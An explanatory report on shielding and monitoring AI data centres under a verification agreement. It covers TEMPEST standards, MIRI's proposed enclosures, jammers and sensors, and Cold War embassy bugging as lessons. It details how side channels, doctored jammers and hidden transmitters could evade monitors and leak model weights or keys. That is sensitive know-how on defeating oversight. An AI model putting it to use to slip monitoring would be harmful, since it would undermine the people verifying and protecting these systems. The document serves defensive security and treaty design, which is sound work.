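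*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in In Compliance, compares measurements of two finished or nearly finished rooms. One met NSA 94-106. The other had ICD 705 foil walls, shielded doors, filters and several other extras, but also windows. Its shielding was worse by 55 dB or more on average, and its builders had not yet put up the final layer of drywall, whose screws would pierce the foil.

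To test a room, engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. The NSA's older specification put the transmitter inside, where a real leak would start, while a common civilian standard puts it outside. According to UFGS, an older set of US military guide specifications, testers also check the seams, doors, filters and ducts.

The current guide for rooms under 50 square metres is NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), from the US Navy's engineering command. The builder must bring in an independent laboratory, certify that the instruments are calibrated, and hand over the measurement data. The government may also run its own tests. The builder supplies the schedule for maintenance, inspections and tests, so the interval can differ between rooms. Gaskets wear out, and the builder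 must leave twice as many spares as are installed.

Machines need repeated tests. Boak told his students that five copies of one model could radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that a single machine's emissions could change from day to day with humidity or wear. At one of its buildings, the NSA inspected the surroundings periodically and sent out mobile equipment to measure escaping emissions instead of using a shielded room.

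### Why a data centre is harder than an office

A data hall needs far more power cables, air ducts and doors than a secure office, and each opening can spoil the shielding.

Power lines need filters to limit compromising emissions. One megawatt at 415 volts draws about 1,400 amperes in each of three phases. Power Systems Design shows TEMPEST filters for 5 to 100 amperes, so one megawatt would need at least 14 of the largest filters on each phase, and a large AI data centre uses many megawatts.

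Air has to pass through metal honeycomb. A narrow metal tube blocks radio waves longer than about 1.7 times its width, so the tubes must be less than about 17 millimetres wide to block 10 GHz. They must also be more than three times as long as they are wide to weaken the signal by 100 dB. Removing one megawatt of heat with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 55 cubic metres of air per second. At 2.5 metres per second, that requires 22 square metres of honeycomb, which adds resistance for the fans.

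Water needs less space, but an empty metal pipe 10 centimetres wide lets through radio waves above about 1.8 GHz. A metal pipe can also carry signals along its wall. To reduce these leaks, builders insert a non-conducting section or divide the opening into narrow tubes.

Even thousands of fibres are easy to handle, because glass doesn't conduct electricity and the fibres can pass in bundles through narrow metal tubes at little cost. The splitters and re-transmission equipment address the separate problem of the light inside the fibres.

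People can also undermine shielding. Boak mentioned that the Navy had put its computers in a large shielded room but kept the door open most of the time.

Shielding single racks avoids some of this. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* is a commercial cabinet with vents and an optional fan tray, which the maker says provides up to 100 dB of shielding at frequencies up to 10 GHz. But AI racks need much more cooling and power than ordinary ones. MIRI expects that meeting NSA 94-106 around them would be complex, so it proposes cheaper enclosures combined with jamming.

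### What AI security standards ask for

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate emission controls outside classified sites. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, introduced a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for a data centre that only runs finished models. The design relies on strict partitioning, one-way links and formally verified protocols.

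*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, has the most specific requirements for emissions. Any computer with a network path to the protected models must sit in a room that follows the applicable parts of ICD 705. The room needs radio shielding, power conditioning that prevents analysis of the power line, soundproofing, and no wireless devices. Racks that handle the weights of the most sensitive models need their own enclosures built to NSA 94-106.

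In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation, how to isolate power and cooling that several secure rooms share, and which TEMPEST zone category applies. They also want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, which would make copying a large model too slow to be useful. A radio leak would bypass that limit, and the limit does little to protect a key, which is small enough to leak quickly anyway.

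Companies would certify their own sites, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives. This uncertainty may matter less to a prover worried about theft, because a company that approved a leaky room would be the one stolen from.

### What an emissions limit in an AI agreement would have to state

A prover can shield its own hall without a treaty, but it needs one to limit emissions from equipment the verifier installs and to keep the right to shield and jam near the verifier's sensors. The history of TEMPEST suggests what negotiators would have to settle.

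The *frequency band* could be the one in NSA 94-106, 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which includes the frequencies in the Kraken and ModelSpy experiments. For magnetic signals below 1 kHz, the agreement would need to set a minimum distance instead.

The limit on emissions should apply at the nearest point where the verifier has equipment or people, as well as at the fence. The 15-metre rule was meant for an enemy outside the area the owner controlled, but under an AI agreement the verifier's taps and sensors are inside it, perhaps a metre from a rack.

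The *level* has to be the strength of the signal at that point. Attenuation alone is not enough, because a machine with strong emissions behind a 100 dB wall may leak more than one with weak emissions behind a 60 dB wall. The level also has to be given with a bandwidth, because at the same signal-to-noise ratio, 10 MHz of radio spectrum can carry 1,000 times as much data as a 10 kHz gap in a power filter.

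The hardest thing to agree on is who measures the emissions and whose instrument they use. A receiver sensitive enough to check the limit may also be good enough to eavesdrop, so a prover won't want the verifier's receiver next to working machines. But if the verifier relies on the prover's readings, it can't tell whether the prover has tampered with them.

The parties can avoid much of this conflict by testing the walls and the machines separately. While the hall is empty, each side can measure the shielding with its own transmitter and receiver, because there is nothing to steal. Later, they can measure the machines' emissions while the machines run a public model on public data. The prover can test the verifier's taps and computers with its own instruments as often as it likes, including after installation. Because machines of the same type differ, the parties would have to test every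 device or agree on a random sample.

The agreement also needs a deadline and a narrow rule for exceptions. The 1958 policy had no budget or timetable. In December 1964 the Secretary of Defense signed a directive to carry out the national policy that succeeded it, and the NSA's own version took effect only in June 1966.

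## The May 2026 proposal for shielding existing data centres

Shielding a working AI hall to the NSA 94-106 standard would be slow and expensive, because every cable, duct and door needs special treatment. MIRI's survey of side channels, published on 29 May 2026, ends by proposing a cheaper defence for existing data centres that combines thin metal with radio noise, sensors and inspections. Cankaya, who finished the working paper on verification a month later, developed the defence in a three-week study, and there is no known prototype.

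The defence is designed to stop a prover from cheating, so the verifier installs much of the equipment. Much of it would also help a prover who fears theft by the verifier, but the verifier would own the jammers and sensors.

### A metal box around eight racks

MIRI's example puts a shielded box around a group of eight NVIDIA racks, which have 72 chips each and cost about $32 million in total. Such a group can work on its own if its models only answer users. Its customer traffic needs less than 10 Gbit/s, which a few fibres can carry, so the box needs few openings for data.

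| Path | What closes it | Speed without it | Effect of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Enclosure, metal between racks, jammers | 100 kbit/s through concrete | Up to 100 dB for the best enclosures, less for cheap ones |
| Power cables | Filters, plus noise on each cable | 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s for 64 cables with ordinary filters (calculated) | Tens of bit/s left per cable |
| Electric signals in cooling water | Grounding, free fall of water | Hundreds of kbit/s (calculated) | Falling water breaks the circuit |
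| Sound in air | Enclosure, bent ducts, inspections | 180 kbit/s over 6 metres | 88 dB per thick panel, 15 to 25 dB per bend |
| Vibration in racks and floor | Air gaps, damping mounts | 17 Mbit/s through steel | Not measured |
| Sound in pipes | Free fall of water | 4 Mbit/s through steel and water | Not measured |
| Extra signals in fibres | Optical re-transmission | Megabits per second (estimated) | Only the official bits pass |

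The enclosure is a box of sheet steel with at least five sides and a door for maintenance. At 800 MHz, the frequency used in the BitJabber experiment, every 7 micrometres of mild steel weakens a signal by about 9 dB, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick would in theory weaken it by more than 1,200 dB. Any signal that escapes therefore does so through gaps. BitJabber's signal carried more than 8 metres from a computer case with a glass side and about 3 metres from an ordinary metal one. By the free-space formula, the metal case weakened the signal by only about 9 dB more than the glass-sided one.

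MIRI therefore proposes routing the air, water and cables through conduits with at least two right-angled bends, adding honeycomb mesh, and relying on jamming for any remaining leakage. Metal sheets between the racks stop them from signalling to each other at close range. The racks must not touch the enclosure, because contact would conduct both electricity and vibration.

Cooling water also conducts electricity. MIRI considers a column of treated water 2 metres long and 1 square centimetre in cross-section, with a resistance of about 20 million ohms. A signal of a hundredth of a volt would still be 34 dB above the thermal noise in a band about 100 kHz wide, which allows about 1.1 Mbit/s by the Shannon–Hartley formula. The remedy is to ground the pipes and the water to the enclosure, and to let the water fall through air into a transparent tank. The air gap interrupts both electric signals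 and sound, and would expose any cable threaded through the coolant line.

At the enclosure's edge, the verifier's own devices re-transmit the bits in each fibre, so no light from the prover's machines leaves the enclosure. A group of machines that answers users needs only a handful of these devices, but one that trains models would need hundreds. Where that costs too much, MIRI suggests a single sensor that switches at random between many fibres and checks for unusual light.

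A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. A metal plate on top of the glass would block radio emissions.

Inspectors could check most enclosures quickly by switching on a jammer inside and measuring how much of its signal escapes. Opening a server takes longer and stops its work, but can reveal undeclared drives. X-rays can show whether a part differs from a known good one, and laboratories could take a few machines apart completely. Even with complete teardowns, MIRI is unsure whether the inspector or a state skilled at hiding hardware would have the advantage.

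### How the decibels add up to −62

One of MIRI's worked targets is 1 kbit/s across a radio band 1 GHz wide. When a signal is much weaker than the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula simplifies to

C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/N.

S/N therefore has to be 1,000 / (1.44 × 10⁹), or about 7 × 10⁻⁷. That is −62 dB, a signal 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI breaks the ratio into parts that the verifier can influence:

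S/N ≤ P × a / J.

P is the strongest signal a sender can transmit without being discovered, a is the fraction of that signal that gets through the metal, and J is the power of the jamming noise.

The fear of detection limits P only if the verifier's sensors can work while the jammers are on. Military engineers call this look-through. The jammer can pause briefly while the sensor takes a reading, or it can run continuously while the sensor subtracts the noise, which is possible because the verifier knows the noise's exact form. Subtraction has removed 39 dB in ordinary radios, a reduction to about one eight-thousandth of the original power.

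Suppose a sender stays below the noise that remains after subtraction, to avoid discovery. Its signal is then at most 39 dB below the full jamming noise, and the metal has to supply the other 23 dB:

−39 dB − 23 dB = −62 dB.

This split is only an illustration, and better radios would change it. *Jamming-assisted Proactive Eavesdropping over Two Suspicious Communication Links* (2019) cites a technique that removes up to 110 dB. With that much subtraction, the sensor's own thermal noise would set the limit. Thermal noise across 1 GHz is about 4 × 10⁻¹² watts at room temperature, so 6 microwatts of jamming noise at the sensor would be 62 dB stronger. Detection alone could then, in principle, be enough.

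Pausing the jammer works better for sound than for radio. If the sender is 3 metres from the jammer and the sensor, the silence takes time to reach it, and the last of its signal takes the same time to return. The sensor can therefore detect even a sender that reacts instantly, but only for 20 billionths of a second by radio, compared with about 17 thousandths of a second by sound. The jammer's radio noise may also echo inside a metal box for longer than those 20 billionths of a second.

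The jammers have to cover every frequency that could carry a signal. A 1 MHz gap in the jamming would carry 1 Mbit/s, a thousand times the target, if the signal there were as strong as the background noise.

The formula weakens the signal by the factor a but leaves the noise at full strength. This is correct for a receiver exposed to the full noise, such as one behind a metal sheet in the next rack. But MIRI puts the jammers inside the enclosure, so the metal weakens both the signal and the noise before they reach a receiver outside. If the signal is 39 dB below the noise inside, it is still 39 dB below it outside, and the limit is about 180 kbit/s.

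The metal helps again only when it weakens the noise below the natural background outside. If the noise inside is 62 dB above that background and the signal is 23 dB above the noise, the enclosure has to weaken the signal by 85 dB, not 23, to bring it down to the background. That is close to the requirement in NSA 94-106. A cheaper fix is a second set of jammers outside the enclosure, but the hall or the building would then have to contain their noise. MIRI counts on the enclosure to do that, and leaves aside whether jamming is legal.

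### The weak point at the power cables

Power filters can't easily block low-frequency signals. A filter that cut off just above the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz would waste a lot of power, so manufacturers set the cutoff at least ten times higher, even in filters for secure government rooms.

The sender may not need special hardware to use that gap. In one experiment that MIRI cites, a program on an ordinary computer sent 1 kbit/s by varying how much power the processor drew. *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2025) examined the power signal of an enterprise server rack for side and covert channels.

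MIRI proposes putting noise on every cable, with a sensor that subtracts it, which should cut each cable's leak capacity to tens of bits per second. At 20 bit/s per cable, a group of 64 cables would carry 1.3 kbit/s in total. Each signal would have to stay about 29 dB below the noise.

That may take a lot of noise. Suppose a rack draws 130 kW through eight cables and a program varies the current in one cable by 1 per cent. Noise 29 dB stronger than that signal would have to vary the current by about 27 per cent. The sensor can't be set to reject variations of 1 per cent, because honest work on AI chips can cause much larger ones. Those larger variations also help hide the signal from the receiver, so less noise would probably be enough. A battery that keeps the rack's draw from the grid constant might be better, since it would weaken the signal at its source.

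Small leaks also add up across a site. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 174 groups, and if each leaked 1 kbit/s, together they could send a terabyte in about a year and a half. MIRI treats the edge of the whole data centre as a further boundary, but the same mains power has to cross it too.

### What it would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts to shield each group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. An enclosure needs about 68 square metres of steel sheet, which weighs half a tonne and costs $310 to $445 as raw material. Cutting and assembling the sheet costs more than the steel itself.

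The main uncertainty is the price of the power filters. Manufacturers make them to order, largely by hand, and MIRI could not find out what they would cost in large numbers. The low end of its range is based on the price of the main components, doubled to allow for assembly and testing. The whole budget comes to between $550 and $2,300 for each of the 64 cables, and it must also cover the jammers, the sensors and the box.

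The estimate covers only parts and assumes they are mass-produced for AI data centres worldwide. Guards and inspectors cost extra, and a complete teardown of ten racks would destroy or disassemble about $40 million of hardware. Training clusters would also cost more, because re-transmitting their much heavier traffic could alone cost a few per cent of the price of the servers.

The June working paper leaves the main engineering questions open. Cankaya recommends starting with radio and power lines, but lists look-through jamming among the things still to be demonstrated. He considers it an easy project for electrical engineers, with parts little more exotic than household electronics. The list also includes filters and enclosures that factories can produce quickly, and a test in which a hostile team tries to run undeclared work on monitored machines and get the results out.

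### When the verifier is the thief

Any judgement of how well the defence would work against a verifier trying to steal information rests on analysis, and the changes suggested below are inferred from physics rather than from tests.

The parts without electronics need little change. Steel, air gaps, falling water and damping mounts work the same way whoever is suspected, and both sides can inspect them. The prover can buy and install them and let the verifier check the result.

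The target does need to change, because a leak too slow for secret training can still carry keys, code and design notes.

MIRI deliberately leaves some slow channels open, including the magnetic field. ODINI used magnetic fields to send 40 bit/s over 1.5 metres through a metal cage. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about six seconds. A prover who fears theft has to keep the verifier's equipment at a distance or store its keys on machines that the equipment can't get near.

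### Whose noise

Jamming does not protect against the party that generates the noise, because that party may be able to subtract it. Suppose the verifier's jammers limit leaks over a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s, and an accomplice outside knows the exact noise. If the accomplice can reduce the noise by 39 dB through subtraction, the limit rises to 7.9 Mbit/s. The accomplice would also have to work out how the noise changes on its way out of the building, but radio engineers routinely solve similar problems.

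Simultaneous jamming and eavesdropping is an established research subject. *Jamming-assisted Proactive Eavesdropping over Two Suspicious Communication Links* models a monitor that transmits noise while it spies on radio links. In its simulations, the monitor's own noise hardly hindered its eavesdropping once it could remove 75 dB of that noise.

The verifier's jammer creates two more risks. First, it points a radio beam of known form at the racks, and a chip reflects the beam slightly differently as its circuits switch. An attacker can measure the reflection to learn about the computation, even if the chip's own emissions are weak. Second, the jammer is a powerful transmitter whose output is supposed to look random. Encrypted data also looks random, so a doctored jammer could broadcast stolen secrets while appearing to work normally.

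Giving the jammers to the prover only reverses the problem, since a cheating prover could subtract the noise and recover its own smuggled signal. The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use for packet numbers doesn't help either, because it gives both sides the same random numbers, and here neither side can be allowed to know all of the noise.

If the prover and the verifier each put a jammer in the same box, neither could listen. But the verifier's sensor could not subtract the prover's noise, so that noise could mask a smuggled signal. To restore the 39 dB that detection contributed, the verifier's noise would have to be 39 dB stronger than the prover's. If the prover used 1 watt, the verifier would need about 8 kilowatts.

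A better arrangement puts the two noise sources on opposite sides of the metal enclosure. The verifier's noise source and sensors stay inside, where the sensors check for smuggled signals. The prover's noise source goes outside, around the enclosure, to cover whatever leaks out. Only the prover can subtract this noise, and the metal keeps most of it away from the verifier's sensors. A listener outside also receives the full noise, as MIRI's formula requires.

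The prover still has to check that the verifier's noise contains no hidden data. The verifier could generate the noise from secret seeds, give the prover hashes of the seeds in advance, and later reveal the seeds for moments the prover picks at random. The prover would then recompute the noise from those seeds and compare it with its own recording.

Revealing too much of the noise would help a cheating prover, who could subtract it from old recordings and recover smuggled data. If the verifier revealed 0.01 per cent of the noise, or about nine seconds a day, a prover who could subtract 39 dB would recover less than 1 kbit/s on average. With that much revealed, a jammer that hid data in 1 per cent of all seconds would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about five weeks. The checks would probably miss a much briefer theft, such as that of a single key, so the enclosure also has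 to contain the jammer's signal.

The devices on the power cables need similar treatment. Each would measure the current in a cable to subtract its own noise, so it would also be well suited to recording what the rack is doing. The prover could fit its own filter and noise source farther along the cable, but the verifier's device would still need a controlled output.

Fibres are simpler, because two re-transmitters can be placed in series. The inner one belongs to the verifier and removes anything the prover's machines have added to the light, while the outer one belongs to the prover and removes anything the verifier's device has added. The outer one has no link to the servers, so it receives only the traffic that the taps have already recorded.

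### Whose sensors

MIRI suggests placing sensors close to where a hidden signal would start, before any metal has weakened it. This is also the best place to eavesdrop on the chips.

As with the taps, inspection alone would not make such a sensor safe, so the prover has to control what leaves it. The sensor's electronics could sit in their own metal case, with power supplied through the prover's filter. A single fibre would carry the sensor's output, and a splitter would send the prover a copy. The sensor should have no lasting memory, and the prover should keep or destroy it when its service ends.

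A simple circuit could also limit the information the sensor passes on. After subtracting the noise, it would average the remaining power over one second and output only that number. A steady transmitter would still raise the average, while signals from a model's individual layers, which last only thousandths of a second, would blur together. But a short burst from a cheating prover might also be lost in the average.

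This conflicts with part of MIRI's approach to deterrence. The survey recommends keeping some capabilities secret, so that a cheating prover doesn't know how weak a signal the verifier can detect. A prover that fears theft can't accept this, because a sensor of unknown sensitivity might be recording its secrets. The two sides would have to agree on a maximum sensitivity and test it together, which would weaken the deterrent.

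The prover also needs its own sensors. If the verifier had planted a transmitter in the hall, it could keep its sensors from reporting it, and nothing in MIRI's defence would then warn the prover. The prover's receivers would work best outside the enclosure, where the prover could subtract its own noise.

Taking hardware to a laboratory has a similar flaw. A server sent for teardown may carry model weights or customer data on its drives. The prover would want to wipe or remove the drives first, but the verifier would worry that the prover was destroying evidence of cheating. One solution is to take the machine apart on site, with both sides watching, and let only parts without memory leave.

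### What an alarm may say

Cankaya would let the verifier's sensors send only an alarm when they detect a violation. Even an alarm can carry information, because the sender chooses when to raise it. An alarm that can go off in any second of the day carries about 16 bits. In a data centre with 174 groups of racks, an alarm that also identifies the group carries nearly 24 bits. Frequency and signal strength would add more.

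A safer alarm gives one yes-or-no signal for the whole site each day at a fixed time, so it can carry at most 365 bits a year. If the two sides also allow no more than two false alarms a year before an investigation, the limit falls to about 16 bits. The response would be slower, and the search would be harder because inspectors would not know which of the 174 groups to open.

The threshold also has to be fixed. A verifier able to adjust it remotely could try different settings and learn from each yes or no how strongly the machines were radiating. A side that wants a new threshold should have to ask the other side and wait for a joint test.

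Limiting false alarms also gives a hostile verifier fewer pretexts for sending inspectors inside. Each alarm might justify opening an enclosure, which brings people close to the racks and interrupts the shielding.

### The listener outside

Listening from outside does not set off an alarm. The listener picks up the ordinary emissions of working chips, which MIRI's sensors have to tolerate because they are always present. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes a hypothetical thief who carries ModelSpy's equipment down a hallway in a backpack.

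The 39 dB that fear of detection contributed against a cheating prover therefore does not apply here. If the chips radiate a microwatt in a 1 GHz band, the enclosure reduces that by 40 dB, and the prover adds a milliwatt of noise just outside, the signal is 70 dB below the noise at any point equally far from the chips and the noise source.

A listener with several antennas can undo some of this protection by separating signals that arrive from different directions. *On Limitations of Friendly Jamming for Confidentiality* describes such an attack, which recovered data hidden under protective noise, and concludes that this kind of noise can't guarantee strong secrecy in all settings. The prover can make the separation harder by emitting its noise at the vents and door seams where the signal comes out.

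With the signal 70 dB below the noise, a thief who only listens would find it very hard to use. But a planted program that varied the chips' work could still send up to 144 bit/s in theory, enough to leak a key in about two seconds. To make that take a year, the signal would have to be about 142 dB below the noise. This would need roughly 18 kilowatts of noise with a 40 dB enclosure, or 18 milliwatts with a 100 dB enclosure. A cheap enclosure with strong noise may suit a verifier worried about smuggling, but a prover worried about its keys would do better to pay for better shielding.

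## The US embassy in Moscow: bugged gifts, typewriters, walls and a recruited guard

A shielded room protects secrets only if nothing hostile is already inside it. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence bugged the American embassy in Moscow and the ambassador's house by hiding listening devices in a gift, in office machines and in the frame of a new building. It also recruited one of the Marines who guarded the embassy. Much of the public record on the devices comes from *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history.

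The embassy stood on Soviet soil, so the Soviet Union controlled the customs post, the builders and the electricity. A prover usually controls all of these at home, so it is in a stronger position than the Americans were. But a prover would have to accept the verifier's taps and sensors, whereas the Americans never agreed to have Soviet devices in their offices.

### A gift with no battery

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside. By Maneki's account, the Soviets had been able to listen to the ambassador's conversations for six years.

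The device was little more than a thin membrane and an antenna, with no power supply. It did nothing until someone outside aimed a radio beam of the right frequency at it. The antenna then sent part of the beam back, and voices in the room moved the membrane, which slightly changed the returning signal. A search for radio transmitters would find nothing unless the beam was on.

A verifier's tap could contain a similar device, and a prover who measured the tap's power use would miss it. The jammers in MIRI's proposal could supply the beam. Before installation, the prover could aim its own beam at each device over a wide range of frequencies and look for reflections that change with sound or with the device's activity.

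### Sixteen typewriters

In 1983, the NSA learned that a friendly country had found an advanced Soviet bug in its embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the country as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA analysts examined the bug and judged that nobody would build the industry needed to make it just to spy on a single target. In February 1984, President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, which would replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and bring the old machines to the United States for inspection.

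About ten tons of equipment went into the embassy and eleven came out. Staff carried most of it by hand, because the Soviets switched off the lift for maintenance after the first day. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectric typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive offices. Of the 44 typewriters that went back to the United States, six contained bugs. Inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16.

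Each bug sensed the movements of the typewriter's parts and sent the data in short radio bursts to a nearby listening post. It could not detect spaces, tabs, backspaces or hyphens, and some characters were ambiguous, so the listeners probably had to work out parts of the text from context. The bugs encoded each keystroke in four bits, so a typist who struck five keys a second would have produced 20 bit/s, the slowest speed in the table of leak times.

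Even such a slow channel was valuable, because it carried the text before it was encrypted. Many NSA specialists had expected to find the bug in a cipher machine, and the technicians examined the cipher equipment before the typewriters. A tap that handles readable customer traffic would be a similar target.

The first bugged typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976 and the last batch in January 1984, a month before Reagan approved the search. The Soviets produced five versions of the bug in that time. Soviet agents most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the machines, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one. The investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

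Nobody could work out how much the Soviets had learned. The FBI tried to establish where each of the 16 machines had been and who had used it, but the State Department destroyed its records every two years, and staff moved to new posts just as often. A prover should therefore keep a permanent log of where each of the verifier's devices has been. If one turns out to contain a bug, the prover can use the log to work out which keys to replace and which models to treat as exposed.

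### Eight years of failed inspections

American teams searched the embassy for bugs throughout this period, often with equipment designed in the 1950s. The bugs transmitted in bursts too short for this equipment to detect, and the Soviets could switch them off by remote control when a team was in the area. The bugs also used the same frequencies as Soviet television stations, whose strong signals helped hide them.

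These failures are relevant to the sensors in a data centre. If the prover swept the hall only once a month, the verifier would have time to switch off a hidden transmitter before each sweep. The prover's receivers therefore have to run continuously, keep a record, and detect very short signals.

Inspectors came close to finding the typewriter bugs in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but couldn't explain it. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the motor and other electrical parts, assuming a bug would need to draw power there. Maneki explains that the bugs in use at the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. But her list of deliveries includes one typewriter with a mains-powered bug that reached Moscow in November 1977, so the technician may not have examined that machine.

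In 1984, the NSA compared X-rays of every returned machine with those of a known standard. About 25 people worked on the search six days a week. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw unexpected circuits in the keyboard area.

The next morning, the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug, since some typewriters had memory that could account for extra circuits. The circuits' unusual position, in a metal bar, persuaded them that they had. The technician later said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after so many hours of looking at X-rays.

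### What each check can find

GUNMAN suggests several defences against tampered equipment.

One precaution is to buy from several sources. The Soviets had most likely altered the 16 IBM typewriters on the way to the embassy, so a second delivery route might have helped, but a second manufacturer would not have if its machines had passed through the same customs post. The Soviets themselves sent typewriters for classified work to their embassies only in diplomatic pouches, and banned electric ones for such work.

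A prover can buy servers through several dealers without revealing which will go into the most sensitive halls. It is harder for the prover to protect itself this way with the taps, because the verifier supplies them all. The two sides could at least agree on a design made from ordinary parts and buy those parts together from shops they choose at random.

To find a bug by comparison, the prover needs a unit it knows to be clean. If the verifier supplies both the tap and the reference unit, both may contain the same bug. The prover could build its own reference from the agreed drawings, or take a unit apart completely and record every component. The NSA similarly X-rayed and dismantled each item of replacement equipment before shipping it to Moscow, and kept the records for later comparison.

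X-rays are quick and leave the device usable. They show where the parts are but not what a chip does, and they would miss the changes to trace impurities that Cankaya worries about.

Seals protect a device after inspection. The NSA coated components with a material that would reveal tampering, packed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy, and put microscopic marks on the staples of the crates. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the door. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment.

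Seals also depend on the people who use them. In 1984, an NSA chemist visited a naval ship and asked the officer in charge of encryption keys where he stored them. The officer had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, and he said the plastic bags were excellent for keeping fish bait.

### How many units to destroy

A complete teardown finds more than an X-ray but usually destroys the device, so the prover can do it only to a sample. By the formula for auditing records, if a share p of a large batch contains bugs, n random teardowns find at least one with probability

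1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Moscow embassy had 13 bugged typewriters and needed about 250 in total, so roughly 5 per cent contained bugs. At that rate, tearing down 20 randomly chosen typewriters would give a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one bug, and tearing down 59 would give a 95 per cent chance.

This assumes that the inspectors recognise a bug when they see one. If they recognise it only with probability r, the formula becomes

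1 − (1 − r × p)ⁿ.

| Units taken apart | Inspectors recognise every bug | They recognise half | They recognise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 0% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% | 0% |

Inspectors who recognise only half of the bugs need about twice as many teardowns for the same confidence. If they look in the wrong place, as the technician did with the battery-powered typewriters in 1978, no number of teardowns will help. The middle column is also optimistic, because it is calculated as if each miss were independent. Bugs in one batch usually share a design, so an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the rest.

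Sampling is much weaker against a thief who needs only one device. If a verifier delivers 200 taps, one of them bugged, and the prover takes 20 apart, the chance of finding the bug is only 10 per cent. The verifier could instead deliver 400 taps for a site that needs 200, and the prover could pick 200 at random to install and open the rest. That raises the chance to 50 per cent but doubles the price.

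After delivery, the prover has to choose which devices to inspect, and the verifier should not know in advance where any device will go. Otherwise, the verifier could send clean units for inspection and put the bug in the one meant for the auditing environment. Some of the same problems arise under arms treaties, which have their own rules for checking inspectors' equipment.

### A building with no spare copy

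The United States began building new embassy offices in Moscow in 1979. In ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), an oral history from interviews with American diplomats, William Brown describes touring the unfinished building with Secretary of State George Shultz in 1987. Technicians had bored into the structure and found transmitting elements in its supporting columns. Brown called the building "one huge, KGB radio station".

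American security specialists had supervised the work, and the US Navy had sent construction teams to guard against bugging, but according to Brown the devices went in anyway. He advised Shultz to plan on staying in the old embassy, which was run-down but usable, for another ten years, and he says it took that long. The US government eventually rejected the new building as it stood.

Random teardowns work for typewriters because there are many alike, but a building has no spare copy for inspectors to break open. If its columns and wall panels arrive ready-made, each side could pick some at random to smash, as with the taps. Concrete poured on site can't be sampled this way, so guards would have to watch every stage of the pour, which evidently failed in Moscow.

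The prover would be safest building its own hall and auditing environment with its own workers. It couldn't do this in the neutral data centre that the Oxford group proposes, because the parties would build it together and each would fear that the other had hidden devices in the concrete. Each side would probably want its own walls inside the shared shell. MIRI's free-standing metal enclosures would also help, since they put a barrier between the racks and any receiver in a column.

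### The guard

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was a Marine guard at the embassy. He became involved with Violetta Seina, a Soviet translator who worked there, although the Marines banned such relationships. She introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer named Aleksei Yefimov.

Accounts differ on how they met. ADST puts the first meeting at the Marines' annual ball in November 1985. In *United States v. Lonetree*, the military appeals judge Byrne describes a "chance" meeting in a Moscow subway station (the quotation marks are Byrne's). Byrne writes that Lonetree had often expressed admiration for the KGB, which had apparently judged him ready for an affair that would lead to espionage.

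A military court convicted Lonetree in 1987 of giving Soviet agents the names, addresses, telephone numbers and photographs of undercover American intelligence officers. It also found that he had passed on floor plans and lists of who worked in which office for the embassy in Moscow and the one in Vienna, where he served later. ADST reports that he also handed over bags of top-secret cables due for burning, but these do not appear in Byrne's summary of the convictions. The court sentenced him to 30 years. A senior officer cut this to 25, and Lonetree served nine.

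According to Tulloch's *Sex-for-Secrets Scandal*, the guard confessed to the CIA's station chief in Vienna in December 1986, before any inspection had exposed him, and the government began investigating only then.

Officials soon suspected that Lonetree and a second Marine had let the KGB into the embassy's most sensitive rooms, and the head of the Navy's investigative service assured senators that both men's confessions were valid. The government recalled all 28 Marine guards from Moscow. But when the court convicted Lonetree, he was the only Marine charged with spying, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sgt. Lonetree Convicted of Espionage*. Prosecutors dropped the claim that he had led Soviet agents through the building. *Lonetree, US Marine Convicted of Spying Appeals*, a press report on his later appeal, reports that investigators had become convinced this never happened.

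The suspicion itself also did damage. When Brown arrived, a security officer sat beside each Marine on duty. Visiting members of Congress and their staff wrote messages on children's erasable slates because they assumed the KGB could hear every room. Brown also learned that Communist security services had blackmailed or recruited American diplomats over the years, some of them senior. When he suggested lie-detector tests for anyone with access to the most secret rooms, including ambassadors, Shultz, who firmly opposed such tests, turned red.

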